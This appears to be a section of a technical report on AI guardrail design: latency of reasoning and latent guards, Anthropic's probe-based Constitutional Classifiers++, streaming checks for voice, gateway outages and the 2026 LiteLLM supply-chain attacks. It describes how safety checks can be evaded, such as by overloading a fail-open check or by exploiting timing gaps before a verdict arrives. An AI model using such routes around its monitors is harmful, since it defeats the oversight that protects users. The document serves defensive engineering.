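A guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is slower because it generates text one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, GuardReasoner-Omni's average answer of 177 tokens would take 1.8 seconds. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its reasoning guard, ARBITER, took 0.664 seconds per prompt on one NVIDIA H100 processor, while a guard that gave only a verdict took 0.067. The processor could handle 15 prompts a second with the verdict-only guard and 1.5 with ARBITER, so a gateway using ARBITER would need ten times as many processors for the same traffic.

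Shorter reasoning adds less delay. The same paper cites an earlier study in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to the delay, while limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 35%.

Latent reasoning replaces the written explanation with a fixed number of internal steps, in which the model passes vectors to itself instead of words. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) explains that the amount of computation then depends on the number of steps, not the length of an explanation. In the developers' own tests of *RealGuard* (2026), a guard of this kind with 8 billion parameters took 57 ms, compared with 792 ms for a written-reasoning guard of the same size, and was slightly more accurate on requests.

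The drawback is that nobody can read the reasoning afterwards. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that can turn its internal steps back into words on request. It was 133 times as fast as ARBITER when it handled one prompt at a time and returned only its basic decision, but only 3.5 times as fast when it also reconstructed the reasoning. A gateway could limit reconstruction to blocked requests, which users are most likely to dispute.

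*OmniGuard* acknowledges that generating explanations also slows its model down. The model gives its verdict first, so a gateway that needs only the label could stop generation there.

These timings are all for text. FlowGuard's 1.3 seconds, mentioned earlier, covers one image with text, but the image, audio and video times in the examples above are assumptions. An operator would have to measure the actual times on its own hardware.

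### Live speech

A voice call leaves little time for a check because the caller expects an answer as soon as she stops talking, and the right decision may depend on the end of her sentence. "How do I get into a house" could be a burglar's question until she adds "that I've locked myself out of". A filter that acts on the opening words would interrupt her unnecessarily.

A system can transcribe speech as the caller talks and check the partial transcript every few words, without acting on weak evidence. By the time the caller finishes, the system has checked most of what she said, so only the last few words add to the delay. As described earlier, OpenAI checked transcripts in its GPT-4o voice service, and GPT-Live's checks run throughout the call.

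The further the system's text runs ahead of its voice, the less of a forbidden answer the caller hears. People speak roughly 2.5 words a second. Suppose the model writes ten words a second, the voice starts after 0.1 seconds, and the system checks the text every ten words. If each check takes 200 ms, the first verdict arrives after 1.2 seconds, when the caller has heard about three words. After that, the checks stay ahead of the voice. The system could block those three words too by staying silent for the first 1.2 seconds of every answer.

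A model that produces speech only as fast as it plays gives the system no such lead. Ten words then take four seconds, and the caller hears all of them before the check begins. Checking every three words would shorten the wait to 1.2 seconds, but each check would have less new context, and there would be 50 checks a minute instead of 15. If every check reread the whole transcript, the guard would process 3,825 words in the first minute when checking every three words, compared with 1,200 when checking every ten, for the same 150 words of speech.

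Even a check that stays ahead of the speech can catch harmful content too late. The first ten words of an answer may seem harmless until the next ten turn them into harmful instructions, and by then the caller has already heard the first ten. Broadcasters handle a similar problem by delaying live programmes for several seconds, but that delay would disrupt a conversation because the caller is waiting to reply.

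### Constitutional Classifiers++

Written answers shown piece by piece raise the same difficulty, and the evidence about them is better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic, their employer, reduced the computation needed to check conversations with its Claude models. The checks are meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

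The earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. It increased compute by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The output classifier couldn't see the question, so it couldn't judge an answer such as "Yes, but use the second one", which could be about recipes or weapons.

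Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which first checks the prompt and then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, always with the prompt as context. This applies joint reading to the two sides of a conversation. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to process every answer.

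To reduce compute, the first version of the two-stage system used a classifier about a third the size of the main one to screen every exchange and pass on the roughly 10% it flagged as suspicious. Since a flag at this stage leads only to a second check, the small classifier can raise many false alarms without causing refusals. But it still had to process every exchange, so it accounted for about 77% of the system's compute.

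The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers Claude already computes while handling the conversation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe has to score every token before it is clear how the exchange will end. A harmful answer and a harmless one may start with the same words, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%. Training therefore gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that harmless openings could keep low scores. The probe also averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word is not enough to trigger it. Sixteen tokens are roughly a dozen English words, which take a moment to read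 but about five seconds to say. A voice system that used the same averaging might let a caller hear several seconds of a harmful answer.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a full classifier. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. In a shadow-mode test on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges.

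The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
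| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Some of the reduction in computation comes from newer models and better engineering. In the third system, the updated large classifier alone cut computation to a third of the exchange classifier's. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

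Both publications compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, but when the researchers built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it. All these rates are shares of total traffic, so they include any correct refusals. The security results are based on few cases, with 13 serious vulnerabilities for the oldest system and one for the newest, but they give no sign that the newest system, which uses less compute, is weaker.

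The published tests cover text on one narrow subject. A probe might also suit requests that mix photos and text, because it can use layers where the model has already combined them, but that would need separate tests.

Most gateways also can't use the cheapest version, the probe, because they have no access to the model's internals. They would have to use something like the small separate classifier, which made the system about eight times as expensive. A model vendor can run a probe for all its customers, but it would enforce the vendor's rules rather than each customer's.

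Two-stage checking also shortens the line. If a service handles 1,000 exchanges a second and escalates 5.5% of them, the second stage receives 55 a second. One server that can check 100 a second would take an average of 22 ms per exchange, including waiting, whereas checking everything would require more than ten such servers. But if a news event or a faulty update doubled the escalated share, the server would receive 110 a second and the line would grow without limit. The operator therefore has to size the second stage for the worst surge it expects.

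## What happens when a central gateway breaks or is taken over?

When a check falls too far behind its traffic, requests time out and the overload becomes an outage. If the check is part of a gateway that fails closed, every application behind the gateway stops working too. A gateway is also an attractive target for attackers because it may hold the keys to every model a company uses.

### Hours of downtime in a year

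A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 8.8 hours. Suppose a company instead runs four separate services, one per modality, that each work 99.9% of the time, fail independently and fail closed. A request that needs all four gets through only while all four are working, so the company refuses it for

8,760 × (1 − 0.999^4) ≈ 35 hours a year

A text-only request needs just one service, so the company refuses it for 8.8 hours, the same as with the gateway.

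Separate services therefore don't give anyone more hours of service, and give fewer to people who combine modalities. Their advantage is that they rarely all fail at once. A user locked out of the audio service can still type what she would have said, but she can't send anything when a central gateway is down.

This comparison treats the gateway as a single component. Suppose it sends each part of a request to a separate detector service, and the gateway and its four detectors each work 99.9% of the time. Text-only requests depend on two components and would fail for about 17.5 hours a year, while requests with all four modalities depend on five and would fail for about 44 hours. An omni-modal guard running inside the gateway would avoid depending on separate detectors.

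If the four separate services failed open, outages would not cause the company to refuse any requests. But for 35 hours a year, at least part of any four-modality request would go unchecked.

Replicas help against faults in individual machines. Two identical gateways that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently would both be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. But if both load the same faulty policy, they fail together, a common-cause failure like those described earlier for detectors. If one bad policy a year stops every replica for three hours, the company has three hours of downtime however many replicas it buys.

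### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google and Cloudflare have each published a detailed account of an outage that began with bad configuration data. The systems that failed were general traffic controls, which controlled whether a program's call or a web visitor's request could proceed and didn't check the content of prompts. But like an AI gateway, they handled every request and loaded their rules from a central source.

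Google's Service Control checks that callers have permission to use Google's services and are within their quotas. Its design was less distributed than it looked. According to Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), Service Control ran separately in each region and read policies from a regional database, but the databases copied policy data to one another around the world within seconds.

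On 29 May 2025, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the databases. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

The check failed closed, so Google's services rejected external requests. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they finished deploying the "red button", a switch included with the new code for turning it off. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

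Google said the main incident lasted three hours, but some products took longer to recover. A service that runs AI models recovered last, about seven and a half hours after the start. Customers also had trouble finding out what was wrong. Google's status page was down, so the first notice appeared about an hour late, and some customers' own monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too.

*When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) suggests that the team may have relied on the gradual release without knowing that the new code had never run, or may have trusted the red button too much. Forty minutes is fast for a worldwide fix, but the bad policy had spread in seconds.

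Google promised to roll out policy data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, and to keep new code switched off by default. It also promised to keep its monitoring and customer notices working during an outage. It said it would divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that one broken check would no longer stop all requests.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Besides its AI gateway, Cloudflare runs a network that carries ordinary web traffic. Its Bot Management module scores each request on how likely it is that a program sent it, and customers can block likely bots. The module reads a file listing the request traits, called features, that its model uses. Cloudflare updates this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

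According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers changed database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made the query that built the file return duplicate rows. The module normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded. The permission change was still spreading through the database, so good and bad files alternated for a while, and the network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

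The result depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software a customer used. The newer version crashed and returned error pages, so it failed closed. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use them noticed nothing.

The older version didn't clearly fail open or fail closed, because the effect of returning zero depends on what zero means. In Cloudflare's system, zero marked a likely bot, but in OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a zero for a category that the service never checked looks like a harmless result. A detector that can't examine an input should return an explicit error so that the operator can decide what to do.

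Other Cloudflare products failed in different ways. Its login service for companies rejected most users who tried to log in, but existing sessions kept working. Its email filter kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately because it had lost a source of data. Most customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, so they might have been unable to switch off a bot rule.

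The failures began at 11:20 UTC. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, after engineers stopped producing new files and restored an earlier one, and all systems were working by 17:06. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users, to add more network-wide switches for turning features off, and to review how each module fails. It had another outage on 5 December (ThousandEyes, 2025).

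### Bad policy in an AI gateway

An AI gateway also loads rules, thresholds and lists from a central source. A company that releases its gateway software in stages but sends each new policy everywhere at once is still exposed to faults triggered by a policy change. For example, if an administrator entered a blocking threshold as 0.07 instead of 0.7, the gateway would start refusing many harmless requests in every application.

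The Google and Cloudflare outages produced errors within minutes, but a blocking threshold set too high lets harmful items through without producing any. To detect this, an operator could regularly send known harmful items in each modality and confirm that the gateway still blocks them. Occasional tests with text alone wouldn't reveal that the image check had stopped working.

Failing open, as Google promises to do, is riskier for some checks than for others. When a quota check fails open, some customers may exceed their limits for a few hours. When a content check fails open, harmful requests reach the model, and when an identity check fails open, anyone may get in. An AI gateway therefore needs a separate setting for each check. For example, it could let traffic through when its quota check is down but refuse requests when it can't identify the caller.

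### Outages of AI gateways in 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. In its incident reports, LiteLLM (2026) describes several failures of the gateway itself:

- In February, an update added a new Anthropic model to the gateway's price list but not to the list that its access rules used. For about three hours, gateways with certain rules refused every request to that model.
- In April, a fix addressed a fault that froze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds when its database stopped responding. The software running the gateway got no reply to its health checks and killed it, so a brief database fault became a full outage.
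- In September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory over two days. The model provider kept failing, and so did a shared data store. The gateway's record of failed attempts roughly doubled in size with each retry, and one process grew to 61 gigabytes.

The April and September outages both began with a fault in something the gateway depended on, and the gateway's response made the fault worse. The February failure was more like Google's, since the gateway applied its access rules with incomplete data. These reports describe refused or failed requests rather than harmful content that got past a guard.

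Model vendors' central entry points can also fail. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) records about two hours of increased errors on 27 February for customers using the global entry point to its Gemini models. The outage affected a model service, not a policy gateway. A gateway connected to several vendors might have helped by sending requests to a different model.

### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

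LiteLLM was also attacked twice in 2026. On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public store of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the compromise came through Trivy, a security scanner used in their automated build process. Attackers had already compromised the scanner, and GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM attack to a publishing token exposed through it. With this token, the attacker could upload packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release process.

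The malicious versions searched for environment variables, where programs often keep settings and secrets, as well as cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a server outside LiteLLM's control. The advisory reports no change to the gateway's safety verdicts.

The maintainers say the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says they were quarantined at about 13:38, about three hours after that start time. A programming mistake in the malware may have shortened the attack. Trend Micro reports that the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is how people discovered it.

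Estimates of the attack's reach came months later. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock examined 153 gigabytes of stolen data in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that nearly 2,500 organizations were exposed. These figures count organizations with exposed data, but attackers did not necessarily break into all of them.

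LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway) was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. Many of the users at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or had installed an agent framework or tool that installed it that way. Separate defences can therefore be exposed in the same way as a gateway. If the text, image and audio teams each run their own service but all install LiteLLM to call a model, one malicious release can reach all three.

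### A second compromise in October

After March, LiteLLM made its release process more secure. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, describes signed images, a private repository for releases, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. But on 21 October 2026, the process built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes the maintainers' later analysis. In May, someone on the team put the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. In October, an attacker used it to obtain the access token of the organization's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers.

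Earlier that week, the team had relaxed the laptop rule and allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. Requiring two people gave little protection because the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

This time the official public container images were also affected. The malicious package was on PyPI for just under two hours, and the images were available for about two and a half. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though one organization may account for many of them. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. It also tried to read the vendor keys stored in the gateway's database, though researchers warned, according to Help Net Security, that the attempt doesn't prove it succeeded on any particular system.

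Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to AI models, so replacing those credentials the next day would have been too late to prevent their use.

### What an intruder gains from a gateway

Keeping vendor keys in the gateway instead of the applications, as PayPal does, puts many valuable keys in one place. Suppose a company has fifty applications, each with its own key and a 1% chance a year of losing it. If the losses are independent, the chance that at least one application loses its key is

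1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If fifty systems each hold one key and each has a 1% chance of a breach per year, they lose half a key a year on average. A central gateway that holds all fifty keys and has the same 1% chance of a breach has the same average loss. It is much less likely to lose any keys in a given year, but a breach could expose all fifty at once.

A central gateway makes recovery easier because its administrators can replace the vendor keys without changing any application. To limit losses before then, they can use a separate key for each application and vendor, with a spending limit and permission only to call models. Someone who steals one of these keys can run up a bill but can't open the company's databases. Separate keys give less protection if they are all stored in the same database, so the most sensitive applications may need their own gateway or key store.

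An intruder who controls the gateway can steal keys and could also read the prompts, photos and recordings that pass through it, loosen the policy for every modality, and alter the log to hide the change. In 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that, under certain conditions, could have let someone without credentials access protected management functions (LiteLLM, 2026). An intruder who took over a separate audio filter could affect only audio, as long as the filter's credentials didn't work on the other services.

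Guardrails can also leak keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some custom guardrails had returned the whole request, including the caller's credentials, and that the gateway had logged it. Anyone who could read the logs could read the credentials. A guardrail should return only its verdict and whatever details investigators need.

A company could wait a day before installing any new release, which would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. But waiting is risky when a release fixes a security flaw. LiteLLM warns that publishing a fix can show attackers how to exploit systems that don't have it yet, and plans to give organizations the most serious fixes privately first. A company could install urgent fixes sooner, after comparing the package with the public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) points to a mismatch between the two in the March attack, and in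 October the official source code didn't contain the malware either. Checking the signature alone would not have helped in October, because LiteLLM's own release process had signed the malicious version.

### Failing open or closed for each modality

During an outage, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, and *c* the share of those that lead to a harmful answer only because the check is off. For each additional harmful answer, failing open serves

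(1 − *h*) / (*h* × *c*)

harmless requests. In the tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues described earlier, a multimodal guard reduced Pixtral's harmful answers to image requests from 60% to 2%, so *c* was 0.58. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, failing open serves about 1,700 harmless requests for each extra harmful answer. If attackers notice the outage and one request in ten becomes harmful, it serves only about 16.

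Whether to fail open also depends on the protected model. InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 harmful image requests without a guard, so *c* was at most 0.09. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, failing open would serve at least 11,000 harmless requests for each extra harmful answer. An operator who switches models may therefore need to reconsider both the guard and whether to fail open.

Attackers can also cause the outage. If a gateway lets requests through whenever a check times out, an attacker can bypass the check by overloading it. If the gateway blocks those requests instead (failing closed), the same overload could stop the service for everyone. Limiting file sizes and the number of requests from each user reduces both risks.

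The right choice can differ by modality because users can replace some kinds of input more easily than others. The table lists reasonable starting points for a general assistant.

| Check that is down | Effect of failing closed | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Almost every request stops | Switch to a simpler text filter |
| Images | Users can still type and speak | Refuse images |
| Audio | Most users can type, but some people depend on speech | Transcribe the speech and use the text filter |
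| Video | Users can often wait | Hold the video until the check works again |
| Tool calls | The agent stops acting | Refuse actions that nobody can undo |

A service for people who can't see or type well might choose differently for audio. The operator also needs to tell users what has happened, because if the assistant drops the photo of the door without explanation, the locked-out user may get an answer that makes no sense.

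A gateway can apply these settings as effectively as separate defences can, provided its detectors fail independently. If it uses a single omni-modal guard and that guard crashes, every modality loses its check at once, so the gateway needs a simpler check to fall back on.

### A simple fallback check

The fallback could be a small text classifier and a fingerprint matcher for images. Suppose the main guard is up 99.9% of the time and the fallback 99%. If they fail independently, both are down for only about five minutes a year. A fallback that misses 30% of harmful requests is much worse than a main guard that misses 5%, but with it, an attacker who waits for an outage gets through 30% of the time instead of every time.

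The fallback can fail independently only if it doesn't depend on the same policy file, software package or server as the main guard. It also needs regular use. Google's faulty code went unused for two weeks before it caused the outage. Service Control also had no way to stop its copies from overloading the database as they restarted, and Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) guesses that this was hard to test because the system rarely ran under those conditions. An operator could run the fallback alongside the main guard on a small share of normal traffic and compare the results.

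### Staged rollout and recovery

Suppose a bad policy stops all the traffic it applies to, and engineers take 40 minutes to find and remove it. If the policy was released to only 1% of traffic at first, the company loses the equivalent of 24 seconds of service instead of 40 minutes. But this first stage has to include enough requests of every modality to reveal faults. If a service handles 10,000 requests an hour and 2% include speech, a 1% stage would receive about two spoken requests an hour, so a fault in the audio rules could easily go unnoticed. The operator should include a larger share of spoken requests in the first stage, or add recorded test items.

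Staging also delays urgent updates. A first stage of only a few minutes would still have a good chance of catching a policy that crashes the gateway, but it would be less likely to catch one that misjudges an uncommon kind of photo.

When a policy fails, the quickest fix is usually to restore the last good version, as Cloudflare did with its file. A switch that turns off the whole guard also restores service, but it leaves every request unchecked, so a switch that turns off only the newest rule is better. Administrators need a way to reach the switch without going through the gateway, or they may be unable to log in when the gateway fails.

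Service can remain slow after a gateway fault has ended. Suppose a gateway can check 100 requests a second, normally receives 80, and stops for ten minutes. If everyone's software keeps retrying, 48,000 requests are waiting when the gateway restarts. New requests leave it spare capacity for only 20 a second, so clearing the backlog takes another 40 minutes. Similarly, a backlog of login attempts slowed Cloudflare's dashboard again after the main fault had ended.

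Google's remedy for its own surge is randomized exponential backoff. A program that gets no answer waits about one second before trying again, then two, then four, with some random variation so that thousands of programs don't retry at the same time. The gateway can also discard requests whose users have probably given up.

A company might keep an emergency key that lets essential applications call a vendor directly while the gateway is down. Because this key bypasses the gateway, it should be stored separately, require a named person's approval and expire within hours. The applications that use it would also need their own fallback check.
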